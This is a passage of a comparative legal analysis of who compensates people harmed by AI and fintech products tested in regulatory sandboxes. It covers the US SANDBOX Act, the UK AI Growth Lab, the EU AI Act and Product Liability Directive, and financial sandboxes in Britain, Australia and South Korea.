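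The sandbox paperwork would also help the injured person's case. In its application, the firm must describe the reasonably foreseeable risks of lifting each rule and how it will mitigate them. If one of those risks then causes an injury, the firm would struggle to argue that the injury was unforeseeable. The conditions in the firm's agreement may also replace the old standard of care with a new one.

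The injured person might even argue that the waived rule is still evidence of what careful conduct requires. The bill protects a firm from "criminal or civil enforcement" of the rule, and that phrase could mean only that officials may not punish the firm. The firm would answer that the bill allows a waiver of the rule itself. Judges could reasonably accept either argument.

A more ambitious defence would be that the federal waiver overrides state negligence law. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the US Supreme Court blocked a lawsuit claiming that a 1987 car should have had a driver's airbag, because federal regulators had deliberately given manufacturers a choice of safety devices. The Court did so even though the underlying statute had a clause preserving ordinary liability claims. A sandbox firm could similarly argue that a state jury may not hold it liable for omitting a precaution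 that a federal agency chose to waive. The SANDBOX Act's preservation clause would give a consumer a strong reply to this argument, but it would help a bystander less.

### A stopped truck, with two versions of the waiver

Kraus mentions transport regulations that assume a human operator. One requires the driver of a truck that stops on a highway to put out warning devices, such as reflective triangles, within ten minutes. A driverless truck has nobody to do this. Suppose a firm gets the rule waived, one of its trucks breaks down at night, and half an hour later a motorist runs into it and suffers $300,000 in losses.

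If the rule had been in force, she could have shown that there were no warning triangles and that they would have given her time to stop. With the rule waived outright, she needs experts to explain how visible the truck was and what a careful operator would have done. The firm will reply that the agency decided triangles were unnecessary.

American injury lawyers usually work for a share of the award and advance the costs of the case, which they recover only if they win. With invented but plausible figures and a one-third fee, the waiver changes the lawyer's calculation like this:

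| | Rule in force | Rule waived |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 80% | 50% |
| Costs the lawyer advances | $10,000 | $60,000 |
| Expected fee | $80,000 | $50,000 |
| Expected loss on costs | $2,000 | $30,000 |
| Expected return before the lawyer's own time | $78,000 | $20,000 |

She may not find a lawyer, because $20,000 is a low return for a year or more of litigation. If her losses were $6 million, the expected return would be $970,000 even with the rule waived, and lawyers would compete for the case. The waiver therefore does the most damage to claims for moderate injuries, which may be abandoned without any court ruling against them.

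If the agency instead modifies the rule, the agreement might require a flashing beacon visible from 500 feet. If the beacon was broken, the motorist can show a breach almost as clear as a missing triangle. A court might treat the breach only as evidence, because the agreement is not a regulation. But a firm that breaks its agreement also loses the bill's protection from enforcement, so she could argue that the firm was also bound by the original rule.

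If the beacon worked, her position is worse than under the outright waiver, because the firm did what the regulator asked. She must find some other failure, perhaps that the truck could have reached the shoulder before it stopped. An agency that knows little about beacons could easily write a weak condition, which can hurt claimants more than no condition.

### Supporters and critics of the bill

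In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*, Cruz argues that outdated federal rules hold back new products and that the bill has safeguards against health, safety and fraud risks. Common Dreams reports that his office lists the US Chamber of Commerce and the Abundance Institute among supporters. Kraus concedes that delay also harms people, since a slow rule can keep a useful diagnostic tool from patients. A patient the tool would have saved has no claim against the agency that delayed it, and rarely knows she lost anything.

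The consumer group Public Citizen objects that the bill would make public safety optional and treat Americans as "test subjects". It also warns that firms could override laws they dislike, but this is overstated if "laws" includes statutes. In September 2026, *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*, from the Center for American Progress, called the bill an unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation. That worry is fair, given the bill's breadth.

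Some advocates of sandboxes dislike the SANDBOX Act. National Taxpayers Union's *Rethinking the SANDBOX Act* (2025) criticises the bill for concentrating power in the White House, allowing long, broad waivers, and having no way to turn lessons from trials into wider reform. The last complaint seems too harsh, because OSTP would send Congress an annual list of rules to amend or repeal, and Congress could vote on them through a fast procedure. The bigger problem may be how rules get onto that list, since a firm that never had to report injuries to bystanders could appear to have operated safely without the waived rule.

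A bill from Senator Mike Lee would also allow waivers of agency rules in general (U.S. Congress, 2026). Consumer Federation of America (2026) opposes a separate AI sandbox in the CLARITY Act, arguing that it would expose people's savings to untested technology without existing legal safeguards. A definition of economic damage limited to physical harm would be especially unhelpful to savers.

The SANDBOX Act would also have OSTP accept joint applications with state programmes. Texas and Utah, as Kraus notes, have their own AI sandboxes. An injured Texan's position depends on whether a state waiver removes a rule altogether or only stops officials from enforcing it.

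### Britain's AI Growth Lab

The British government has proposed similar powers with firmer limits on what they could change. In October 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) asked for views on a cross-economy sandbox. Its *AI Growth Lab* (2025) proposes that Parliament let ministers create sandboxes for particular uses of AI and modify specified rules for a limited time. Each firm would need a licence with its own safeguards, and the Lab could end a pilot at any time. The SANDBOX Act, by contrast, gives a firm that breaks its agreement at least 30 days to correct the problem before OSTP may revoke the waiver.

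DSIT intends some areas to be "red lines" where no pilot could relax the rules: consumer protection, safety provisions, fundamental rights, workers' protections and intellectual property. It also promises that pilots would not affect redress under consumer law, contract or tort (the branch of law that includes negligence).

The red line on safety seems to conflict with one of DSIT's examples. British regulations on medical radiation, which exist to protect patients, require registered professionals to take legal responsibility for each scan and its interpretation. DSIT suggests that the Lab could modify these regulations to test AI that reads scans without a human. A strict ban on changing safety provisions would seem to rule this out. Perhaps tellingly, when DSIT asks respondents which rules should be off limits, its list of examples leaves out safety.

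Suppose such a system misses a tumour. The patient could still sue, normally by bringing a claim against the National Health Service trust that ran the scan, and a state-backed scheme would pay if she won. Taxpayers would then bear the loss unless the trust could recover it from the developer. English courts do not treat breaking a safety rule as automatic negligence, so a waiver would weaken her case less than an American claimant's. Her case would be difficult because no radiologist had read the scan. She would have to show that the trust was careless in choosing, checking or supervising the software, or that the developer was careless in building it.

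None of this can happen yet, because the Lab that opened in June 2026 only gives advice, starting with legal services. Four bodies, including the Solicitors Regulation Authority and the Information Commissioner's Office, help firms understand the existing rules. According to the UK government's *Advisory AI Growth Lab to support responsible AI adoption in legal services*, legal requirements stay the same and taking part does not amount to approval. A client who gets bad advice from a participating firm's AI therefore has the same claim as any other client.

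The power to change rules needs an Act of Parliament. In a debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *AI Growth Lab* (2026), the Conservative peer Lord Holmes praised the Lab but asked for a single AI bill instead of piecemeal legislation. But the King's Speech in May contained no AI bill and put the sandbox powers in a broader Regulating for Growth Bill, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). HM Treasury's *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth* (2026) says ministers want the powers ready to use in 2027. In late November, Business Quarter's *Government revives business regulation reform executive* (2026) still described the bill as proposed.

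The UK government's *Regulatory sandboxes* (2026), guidance for businesses from July, promises time limits, the ability to stop a test, and "clear responsibilities and protections set out upfront". It does not mention insurance or a compensation fund. The licences would be an obvious place to require a minimum level of cover.

Delivery robots are among the Treasury's suggested uses. Some British laws on what may use pavements date from 1835, and DSIT wants to test robots that do not comply with them. If ministers lifted a ban on such vehicles, a pedestrian who tripped over one could no longer argue that it was there illegally. Her claim would have to rest on a lack of ordinary care or a breach of any licence conditions on speed, lights and supervision.

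## Testing under the EU AI Act

The American and British powers to relax rules for AI tests are still proposals, but the EU has already legislated. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A developer must show that a system meets these requirements before selling it. Before then, it can test the system in a regulatory sandbox under Article 57 or run its own test on real people under Article 60. The developer stays liable for harm either way. But other laws determine when it must compensate an injured person, and the Act does not require it to be able to pay.

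### The two routes

In a sandbox, the developer and a national authority agree on a plan with objectives, conditions and a timeframe. The authority supervises the work and advises on how to comply with the law. The current wording of *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes* allows the authority to suspend a test if nothing effectively reduces a significant risk.

Under Article 57(12), a developer that keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith faces no administrative fines for breaking the AI Act. If another regulator, such as a data protection authority, helped to supervise the test and gave guidance, the developer also faces none under the law that regulator enforces. The developer remains liable, however, for damage that the experiment does to third parties. These presumably include trial participants as well as bystanders, since neither group is a party to the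 plan.

Fines go to the state, so waiving them takes no money directly from an injured person. Her only loss is any extra care that the threat of a fine would have encouraged. She can still try to rely on a breach of the rules in court, as she can under other promises not to enforce a rule.

The exemption may be worth less to firms than it appears, because most of the AI Act's duties begin only when a developer puts a system on the market, which happens after sandbox testing. National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had also postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Relief from data protection fines is probably more valuable, because data protection law applies as soon as a developer uses personal data. But it is debatable whether the AI Act can stop data protection authorities from using powers they hold under other legislation.

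The European Union's *Article 60* lets a developer test a high-risk system in real conditions without joining a sandbox. The developer sends a testing plan to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that polices products on sale. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence. A test may last up to six months, and the developer can extend it by up to six more by notifying the authority and explaining why.

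This route gives no protection from fines. Its main benefit is that the developer can start testing before it has shown that the system conforms to the Act, because a definition elsewhere in the Act says that a real-world test meeting all the conditions does not count as placing the system on the market or putting it into service. A developer that breaks a condition, for example by testing without consent, loses this benefit and may have the same duties as if it had started selling the system.

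The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law of July 2026, opened this route to more products. Article 60 used to cover only the Act's own list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring. It now also covers high-risk AI in products that have their own EU safety laws, such as lifts and toys, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A new Article 60a lets member states allow tests of AI in cars, aircraft and some other vehicles. Carmakers in particular should benefit from wider testing, according to a Council of the EU document on the changes.

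| | Sandbox (Article 57) | Developer's own test (Article 60) | Vehicles and aircraft (Article 60a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | Plan agreed with the authority | Approval, or no answer within 30 days | Plan agreed under a national framework |
| Time limit | Depends on the project | Six months, plus six | Six months, plus six |
| Participants must consent | Yes, in real-world tests of high-risk systems | Yes | Yes |
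| Output must be reversible | Yes, in real-world tests of high-risk systems | Yes | No |
| Protection from fines | Yes, if the developer follows the plan and guidance | No | No |
| Developer stays liable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Insurance required by the Act | No | No | No |

The consent and reversibility conditions apply inside a sandbox because the Act requires authorities to check real-world tests there against Article 60 as well. The authorities may relax the time limit.

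### Consent and reversal

Before the test, the developer must tell each participant about its purpose and length, the right to refuse or leave, and the "possible inconvenience" of taking part. It must also explain how to have the system's output reversed or disregarded. The Act does not expressly require the developer to say who would pay for an injury. Police forces can test without consent if asking for it would prevent the test, but then neither the test nor its outcome may harm the person.

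Only people who participate in the test need to consent. A bystander may not count as a participant, so a developer could meet the consent requirement without telling her anything.

Reversal works best for administrative decisions. If an AI system being tested rejects a job applicant, a recruiter can review the application, although the job may have gone to someone else by then. No one can reverse a physical injury such as a broken wrist. The European Union's *Article 60a* sensibly omits the reversal condition for vehicles and aircraft, since an emergency stop can't be undone, but these tests are also the most likely to injure someone seriously.

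### What the Act leaves out

Article 60(9) makes the developer liable "under applicable Union and national liability law" for any damage during a test. The injured person must still find a law that entitles her to payment and meet its conditions, so the article does not by itself impose strict liability.

The Act does not require the developer to buy insurance or hold assets, and it creates no compensation fund. By contrast, EU law on medicine trials requires a system for compensating injured participants. The AI Act also does not assign the authority a share of the loss, even if the developer caused the harm by following the authority's guidance.

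The Commission must write more detailed rules for sandboxes and could have used them to require insurance. Its draft *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025) does not mention insurance or a fund. Authorities would consider a proposal's "economic viability", but that seems to mean the project's prospects, not the firm's ability to pay a claim. A developer based outside the EU would need a representative who "can be held responsible and liable" for its participation. This would give an injured person someone in Europe to sue, but the draft does not require the representative to have any money either.

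The draft would help more with evidence. Authorities would have to keep secure records of each project, and their final report on it would list any serious incidents. But they could publish the full report only if the developer agreed. The EU's data protection supervisor was still commenting on the draft in March 2026 (EDPS, 2026), and the Commission had adopted no such rules by 1 April, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026).

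Member states could fill some of these gaps themselves. On 4 December 2026, they agreed on common principles for all kinds of sandboxes. The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026) reports that, under the principles, governments should set clear conditions for taking part, which could cover participants' liability. But the principles are a recommendation, and the Commission's September proposal for them was not binding (Divissenko, *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, 2026).

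### The new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which imposes strict liability for defective products, replaces rules from 1985. It covers products released after 8 December 2026, according to the corrected text of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). Older products stay under the old rules. The European Parliament summary gives the uncorrected date, after 9 December, which would exclude a product released on the 9th.

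The revised directive counts software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. Lawyers disagreed about whether the 1985 rules covered software sold without a physical object. DataGuidance's *EU* cites a recital that treats the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer.

The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It does not cover a wrongly refused mortgage or job if the only loss is financial. People harmed in that way must rely on having the decision reversed under the AI Act or on other laws, such as those against discrimination.

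The directive makes it considerably easier for the people it covers to prove their claims. A claimant who presents enough facts to make her claim plausible can ask the court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must keep the order proportionate and protect trade secrets. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. Court-ordered disclosure is a bigger change in much of continental Europe than it would be in the United States, where discovery is routine.

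A court will also presume a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, or if it failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. The court will presume that the defect caused the injury if the injury is typical of such a defect. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant needs to show only that the product was likely defective, or that the defect likely caused the injury. The developer can rebut all of these presumptions.

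A test can weaken the presumption based on a broken safety rule, because a developer has not broken the AI Act's requirements for finished products if they do not yet apply to its system. Other safety laws may still apply. An injured person could also rely on an obvious malfunction without showing that any particular rule was broken.

The developer also has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge at the time. The standard is the most advanced knowledge available, not what the developer knew. A developer runs a trial partly to find unknown faults, but the defence doesn't cover faults that could have been discovered earlier, and laboratory testing could often have revealed them.

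To use this defence, a developer that still controls the system, for example through software updates, must show that the defect remained undiscoverable for as long as it had that control. Once the system has hurt one person, the developer would struggle to use the defence against a claim by a second. Member states may exclude the defence for certain types of product.

### Whether a system on trial is covered

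The directive applies only to products that have been placed on the market or put into service, and a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it did neither. Under the AI Act, a real-world test that follows its rules does not count as placing a system on the market or putting it into service. A developer could therefore argue that people its system hurts during a trial have no product liability claim.

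This argument may fail because the AI Act's exclusion applies only "within the meaning of this Regulation", and the directive has its own definitions. Under the AI Act, putting a system into service means supplying it to a user for first use, or using it oneself, for its intended purpose. Under the directive, it means the first use of a product in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays, if the product has not already been placed on the market. A delivery company that tries out a new robot on a public street seems to meet the directive's definition.

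The EU's top court read a similar defence narrowly in *Veedfald* (2001). A Danish hospital was preparing a donated kidney for a patient when a defective fluid made the kidney unusable. The same county authority ran this hospital and the one whose dispensary had supplied the fluid. The authority argued that it had never put the fluid into circulation, but the court rejected this because the hospital had used the fluid in treatment. A firm that uses a prototype on the public is in a similar position.

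The developer can reply that a prototype is still being made. According to the Commission's guide to EU product rules, handing over a pre-production unit for testing does not place it on the market. That does not settle whether the developer has put the prototype into service by using it. The developer might also argue that a test is research and not a commercial activity, which would be more convincing from a university than from a firm preparing to sell the system.

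A person hurt in a commercial real-world test probably has a product liability claim, although no court has yet interpreted the new definition. Someone hurt in a closed laboratory has a weaker case. The question is easier when the system is already on sale, because the earlier sale would normally make the directive apply. The Commission's draft would admit such systems to sandboxes if the developer plans a substantial modification.

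If the directive does not apply, the injured person usually has to prove fault under national law. The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022 and decided to withdraw in 2025, would have made that easier. Courts could have ordered the developer of a high-risk system to disclose evidence. If the developer refused, they could have presumed that it had breached its duty of care. If the injured person proved the developer's fault, courts could also have presumed that this fault caused the system's harmful output. The proposal covered financial losses and discrimination as well as injuries.

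The proposal would not have fully closed the gap for trials. In a claim against the developer of a high-risk system, the presumption about causation would generally have applied only if the developer had breached specified AI Act requirements, most of which do not bind a developer until it releases the system. The proposal also didn't require insurance.

### A courier in a Madrid lift

Spain started a pilot AI sandbox for high-risk systems in 2022, before the AI Act was final. Suppose a start-up in a Spanish sandbox tests an AI door controller in the lifts of a Madrid office building in 2027. The office workers have consented to the test. A courier who doesn't know about it is standing in the doorway when the doors close hard on her arm, and her losses come to €200,000. The start-up followed its plan, including a door speed that the authority had accepted.

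The authority can't fine the start-up for breaking the AI Act. The courier would first claim under product liability law. A court would probably presume a defect, because doors closing on a person is a fairly obvious malfunction. A crushed arm is a typical result of such a defect. The start-up would argue that it had only tested the controller, but it had installed the controller in a working lift to develop a product for sale. It could also argue that the defect was undiscoverable, since Spain excludes that defence only for medicines and food. It would then have to explain why nobody could have found the fault by testing the doors on an empty lift.

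If the court decided that the directive did not apply, she would have to claim under article 1902 of the Spanish Civil Code, which makes people pay for damage they cause through fault or negligence. The start-up would point to the approved door speed as evidence that it had taken care. The AI Act does not specify whether following a sandbox plan counts as reasonable care, so a Spanish judge would have to decide. She would also normally have only one year to bring a fault claim, compared with three under the directive.

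She might sue the authority that approved the speed. Spain's Law 40/2015 lets people claim for harm caused by the "normal or abnormal" working of public services, so she would not necessarily have to prove that an official was careless. But she would have to show that the approval caused her injury, and Spanish courts often stress that the state is not a universal insurer. She could also sue the building's owner or the lift maintenance company if either was careless. Both are more likely than the start-up to have insurance.

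A successful claim against the start-up may be worth little if the company has run out of money. The directive lets member states use compensation schemes, preferably not publicly funded, when the responsible firm is insolvent, but does not oblige them to create any. Spain's law on financial sandboxes, Law 7/2020, protects claimants better by making firms hold financial guarantees in proportion to the risk, such as insurance or a bank guarantee. Spain could probably demand the same from AI developers, because the AI Act requires authorities to agree on "appropriate safeguards" before a real-world test in a sandbox.

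### Whether liability keeps developers away

Some legal scholars worry that developers will avoid sandboxes if they remain liable for accidents there. Truby, Brown and colleagues raised this concern in *A Sandbox Approach to Regulating High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2022), as did Buocz, Pfotenhauer and Eisenberger in *Regulatory Sandboxes in the AI Act* (2023). Both papers discuss insurance or similar schemes, which could limit developers' risk while protecting anyone harmed.

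Liability might well discourage a start-up from testing at all, but it is a weaker reason to avoid the sandbox in particular, because a developer that tests under Article 60 instead is liable too. The sandbox does add one legal risk, because it produces a plan, official guidance and a record of incidents that an injured person may later be able to use in court. A developer that ignored a written warning from the authority would be much easier to sue.

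Other deterrents may matter more than liability. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, emphasises confidentiality, the lack of any power to relax the rules, and the lack of a presumption that a system complies with the Act once it has completed a sandbox. Financial sandboxes offer modest evidence that firms can tolerate liability. Ahern counted them in about 70% of member states in 2024, and they do not usually exempt firms from civil liability. But there is little empirical research on how well sandboxes work, and a count of programmes doesn't show how many firms stayed away.

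AI sandboxes have had little time to provide better evidence. Each member state originally had to have one running by 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus moved the deadline to 2 August 2027. The Omnibus also allows the Commission's AI Office to set up an EU-level sandbox, planned for 2028. It is hard to say reliably how many AI sandboxes there are in late 2026, partly because several countries run data protection sandboxes that test AI but don't fall under Article 57. The AI Office must publish a list of existing and planned AI sandboxes.

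The European Parliamentary Research Service warns that developers might choose the least strict national sandbox. That choice can also affect what an injured person must prove, because the law of the country where the harm occurs normally governs a fault claim. A pedestrian hit by a robot being tested in France could generally claim against whoever controlled it without proving fault, while in Spain she would usually have to prove fault unless the product liability rules applied.

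## Financial sandboxes in Britain, Australia and South Korea

Regulators have let firms test new financial products on real customers for about ten years, much longer than they have run sandboxes for AI. The customers usually risk money rather than their health, so a regulator can limit the loss in advance, and the firm can repay it in full if it has the funds. Britain, Australia and South Korea have each tried a different way to protect customers.

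### The options Britain considered

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) compared four kinds of protection before it opened its sandbox to firms in 2016. The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox* (2015) sets them out:

| Option | What the customer gets | Main drawbacks, according to the FCA |
|---|---|---|
| Informed consent | A warning about the risks and the available compensation | Less sophisticated customers may not understand that their rights are limited, and cautious ones will stay away |
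| Terms agreed for each test | Whatever disclosure, protection and compensation the firm proposes and the FCA accepts | Customers may lose out if the agreed protection proves too weak |
| Ordinary rights | The same rights as customers of any other authorised firm | The firm must pay fees to the ombudsman and the compensation scheme as well as covering losses |
| Full compensation | Repayment of every loss, including investment losses, by a firm that has shown it has the money | Small firms could not afford it, and customers with nothing to lose may behave unnaturally |

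The FCA chose to agree terms for each test. It acknowledged that requiring full compensation would protect customers best, but it expected that only large firms would then use the sandbox, and it has a legal duty to promote competition.

Full compensation would also have given customers more than the law normally does. An investor whose shares fall has no claim against an adviser who gave suitable advice, but a sandbox firm would have had to repay her. The FCA's worry about distorted results makes sense for investment losses, since people take more risks when someone else covers their losses. It is less convincing for plain errors, such as a payment sent to the wrong account, because a firm can promise to correct its own mistakes without also covering investment losses.

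When the FCA's sandbox launched, JD Supra noted that the terms agreed for each test might commit a firm to restoring the customer's earlier position if the test went wrong. The FCA's own examples rely more on preventing losses. For automated investment advice, a human adviser would check each recommendation before the customer's money moved. The FCA's *Default standards for sandbox testing parameters* allow only sophisticated customers to agree to limit their compensation claims. The firm must tell them what they could recover if the firm failed.

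### When a British sandbox firm fails

Suppose an automated adviser in the sandbox puts a retired teacher's £100,000 into an unsuitable investment and she loses all of it. She would complain to the firm first. If it refused to pay, she could go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, a free service that decides what is fair and reasonable. The ombudsman does not have to follow the compensation terms that the firm agreed with the FCA.

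If the firm had gone bankrupt, she could turn to the Financial Services Compensation Scheme. The scheme pays up to £85,000 for most investment claims, so she would lose the other £15,000. A levy on financial firms funds it, so the rest of the industry, and indirectly its customers, would bear most of the cost of this failure. She can't sign away her right to the scheme, whatever the terms of the test. Suing the FCA instead would be unlikely to succeed because it has statutory immunity from most claims.

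Neither Utah's AI laboratory nor the EU AI Act has a backstop like this. But the scheme covers only certain products. It does not protect money held with an e-money firm, for example, although such firms must keep customers' money separate from their own.

A waiver can weaken this protection. British law lets private individuals sue an authorised firm for losses caused by a breach of many FCA rules, without proving negligence. If the FCA has waived the rule, there is no breach to sue over. The FCA also warned that a waiver might change how the ombudsman judges a firm that otherwise acted fairly. The compensation scheme would pay only if the firm had broken general law, for instance through negligence or misrepresentation. So if the teacher lost her money because the firm skipped a check that the FCA had waived, she might have to show negligence before the compensation scheme would pay.

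If the FCA promises by letter not to take enforcement action against a firm, the firm is still liable to its customers. However, the FCA thought such a letter might make it harder for customers to claim for breach of statutory duty.

The FCA also runs programmes for AI. Its Supercharged Sandbox gives firms computing power and data for early experiments. AI Live Testing, which took its first firms in late 2025, helps firms test AI that is close to release or already in use with customers. Early participants included the banks NatWest and Monzo. Neither programme needs the new powers that ministers want for the AI Growth Lab, and neither takes liability away from the firm.

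A customer harmed by a bank's AI during live testing therefore keeps the usual routes to compensation, and a large bank can afford to pay. If the bank bought the model from an outside developer, it would have to recover the cost from that developer under their contract. The customer will probably have more trouble finding out that an AI system caused her loss.

### Australia's licensing exemption

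The FCA also considered exempting sandbox firms from authorisation altogether. It rejected the idea because EU law, which then applied in Britain, required many of them to be authorised. It noted that customers of exempt firms would generally lose access to the ombudsman and the compensation scheme.

Australia's Enhanced Regulatory Sandbox, introduced in 2020, exempts firms from needing a licence to test certain financial services for up to 24 months. The conditions of this exemption restore some of the protection that a licence would give customers. A firm must join the Australian Financial Complaints Authority, which works like the British ombudsman, and have adequate arrangements for paying compensation. The law firm McCullough Robertson (2020) says this generally means professional indemnity insurance with at least A$1 million of cover. The firm being tested must also tell customers that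 it has no licence and that some of the usual safeguards do not apply, according to another law firm, Astris Law.

The sandbox also caps the amount of money at risk. According to the Australian Securities and Investments Commission's guidance, *Enhanced regulatory sandbox*, a firm may provide certain services worth up to A$10,000 to each retail client, and its total exposure to all clients may not exceed A$5 million. The Australian Government's *Explanatory Statement* (2020) adds that the total includes related companies, so a firm can't double its limit by setting up a sister company. Loans must be between A$2,000 and A$25,000.

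Caps address the problem of the undercapitalised developer by reducing the possible harm instead of requiring the firm to hold more money. This works much better for financial losses than for injuries. Someone who puts A$10,000 into a simple investment, without borrowing, can't lose more than that. In the Utah example, a $4 prescription renewal led to a $400,000 injury. Limiting the number of patients would make such an injury less likely but would not reduce its cost.

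However, the insurance Australia requires can cover far less than the losses its cap allows. Suppose 500 customers each invest A$10,000 and one software fault wipes out every account, for a total loss of A$5 million. If the firm has no other money, its A$1 million policy pays each customer A$2,000, or 20% of the loss. The policy may not pay even that, since professional indemnity insurance often excludes fraud by a firm's owners. The complaints authority can order a bankrupt firm to pay, but the firm still won't have the money. Australia has had a compensation scheme of last resort for unpaid awards since 2024, but it is designed mainly for licensed firms and may not help customers of an exempt one.

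Lowering the total cap to A$1 million would close the gap but also limit the trial to 100 such customers. Firms already complain about the current limits. The Law Council of Australia called them "too restrictive" in its evidence to the Australian Treasury's *Independent Review of the Enhanced Regulatory Sandbox* (2026).

That review also describes very light supervision. The commission said in 2017 that it would not monitor or supervise sandbox firms, because they would be unlicensed. If it does not respond to an application within 30 days, the exemption starts automatically. However, of 103 applicants since 2020, the commission accepted 19 and rejected 22 for managing their risks inadequately. Most of the other rejections were for incomplete applications.

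Of the 16 firms that have left the sandbox, 12 appear to have stopped operating. A customer who discovers a loss after her provider closes may depend entirely on the provider's insurance for compensation. It would therefore make sense to require fragile firms running short trials to hold insurance that covers claims made after the policy ends.

In September 2026, the Australian government agreed to repeal the current sandbox law so that the commission can design a more flexible replacement. The Treasury's *Government response to the Independent Review of the Enhanced Regulatory Sandbox* (2026) commits the government to strong consumer protection but sets no minimum level of insurance. The review recommended adapting the exemption to each firm and requiring firms to report on their tests. Adapting the exemption could work well for customers if the commission based each firm's exposure limit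 on the losses that firm could cover.

### South Korea's reversed burden of proof

South Korea's Financial Innovation Support Act took effect in April 2019. It lets the Financial Services Commission, the country's main financial regulator, exempt a firm from selected financial laws for two years. Ahn, Lee and Choi's *South Korea* explains that the regulator can extend the exemption once, by up to two more years. A 2021 amendment allowed up to a further 18 months, according to Kim's *Extension of Financial Regulation Sandbox Special Period*.

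South Korea's Act makes it easier for customers to win in court by requiring the firm to prove that it did not cause the damage intentionally or negligently, according to the Financial Services Commission's *Financial Innovation Support Act Passed in the National Assembly* (2018). Suppose an AI payment service sends 5 million won to the wrong account and nobody can establish why. The customer would lose an ordinary negligence claim because she could not show what the firm did wrong. In a Korean sandbox she should win, because the firm could not show that it was careful. This is still milder than strict liability, since a firm with good records of its testing and monitoring could avoid paying.

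Korean law already helps some customers outside the sandbox. *Fintech 2026* (Park, Hong and colleagues, 2026) explains that electronic finance firms are generally liable for losses from forged credentials, processing errors and hacking. A consumer law that took effect in 2021 also requires a firm to prove it was not at fault when a customer sues it for failing to explain a product, according to Asia Economy's *Terminating Product Contracts*. The sandbox rule probably matters most for other kinds of mistake, such as careless investment advice. There is no well-known case of a customer winning compensation under it, so its practical value is hard to judge.

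Ahn and colleagues add that the firm must compensate users for their losses and prepare procedures to ensure this. In practice, this appears to mean liability insurance or an equivalent. The duty is to users, so it may not help a bystander, such as someone whose stolen identity a criminal uses to borrow from a sandbox lender. The regulator also may not grant an exemption if it expects irreversible damage to consumers.

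The Korean state helps to pay for the insurance. Lee, a reporter for DigitalToday, writes that in June 2026 the regulator announced it would raise the share of liability insurance premiums it covers from up to 50% to 100%, as part of a package to help smaller firms. Both Lee and Asia Economy's *FSC to Grant Exclusive Operation Rights Immediately Upon Fintech Sandbox Designation* report that it will also apply financial soundness requirements less rigidly to start-ups. The regulator wants more start-ups to take part, because their share of the firms admitted fell from 56% in 2019 to 7% in 2025.

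Firms could become less careful if the state paid their whole insurance premium. In the earlier example, the $2,000 safeguard saved the insured firm $1,500 of its own expected losses and $2,500 in premiums. If the state pays half the premium, the firm still saves $2,750 and buys the safeguard. If the state pays all of it, the firm saves only $1,500 and does not buy the safeguard. The customer has the same insurance in both cases, but is more likely to need it without the safeguard. A fixed grant towards the premium would avoid this, because the firm would keep any money it saved by being careful.

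### Losses that a cap misses

Exposure caps are based on the money a firm handles, which can be very different from the harm it causes. Suppose a lender's AI system wrongly refuses loans to 1,000 people because of their ethnicity. The lender has lent them nothing, so the refusals don't count towards Australia's A$5 million limit. Each applicant may have to borrow elsewhere at a higher rate. On a A$20,000 loan, an extra ten percentage points of interest costs about A$2,000 in the first year. Someone who misses the chance to buy a home may lose far more, and nobody can calculate the amount reliably.

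Insurance and a complaints scheme would help these applicants only if they knew they had a claim, and one refusal letter does not reveal a pattern of discrimination. Finding that pattern takes the lender's data on all its applicants, so the regulator would need to require the firm to check for bias and report the results. South Korea will face this problem soon, because its regulator plans sandboxes for new methods of credit assessment, as well as for AI that detects rental fraud and scam phone calls.

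Fraud can also cause losses that a cap doesn't limit. A scammer might trick an AI financial assistant into recommending a fake investment to thousands of users, who then send money from their ordinary bank accounts. Their losses could far exceed the value of any service the assistant was permitted to provide, as could losses from an assistant that leaks passwords. A regulator would need to restrict what such tools can access and recommend, as well as how much money the firm handles.

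### What customers have actually lost

Very little is known about customers' losses in financial sandboxes. The Australian Treasury review found that the regulator does not track what happens to participants and has no power to make them report on their progress. It asked for reports but received none, so there is no reliable way to tell whether customers of the 12 closed firms got their money back.

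Britain publishes more about its sandbox, but mainly about how well the firms in it do. In The Global City's *When regulation enables innovation*, the FCA's head of innovation credits the sandbox with getting products to market faster and helping firms build in consumer safeguards. The article also cites a study that found sandbox firms were 50% more likely to raise money. These are real benefits, but investors can profit from a product that harms some of its customers.

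The largest reported loss connected with one of these programmes involved Popfunding, a South Korean online lending company that arranged loans to retailers against their unsold stock. Lee, Boo and Shim report in *Ambiguous Criteria, Trouble Even If Passed* that fraud and embezzlement there led to losses of 137.8 billion won, more than US$100 million at the time. The Financial Services Commission had selected Popfunding as a "designated agent" in March 2019, and the commission's chairman had visited the company's warehouse and praised its business.

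This is weak evidence about sandbox exemptions, because the selection came just before the sandbox law took effect and the report doesn't link the fraud to an exempted service. But it shows how official approval can cause trouble beyond a test. Some Australian participants told the review that admission gave them "legitimacy" with partners and clients. If a firm uses that reputation to sell its other products, the cap on its test doesn't protect the people who buy them.

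### Competition between sandboxes

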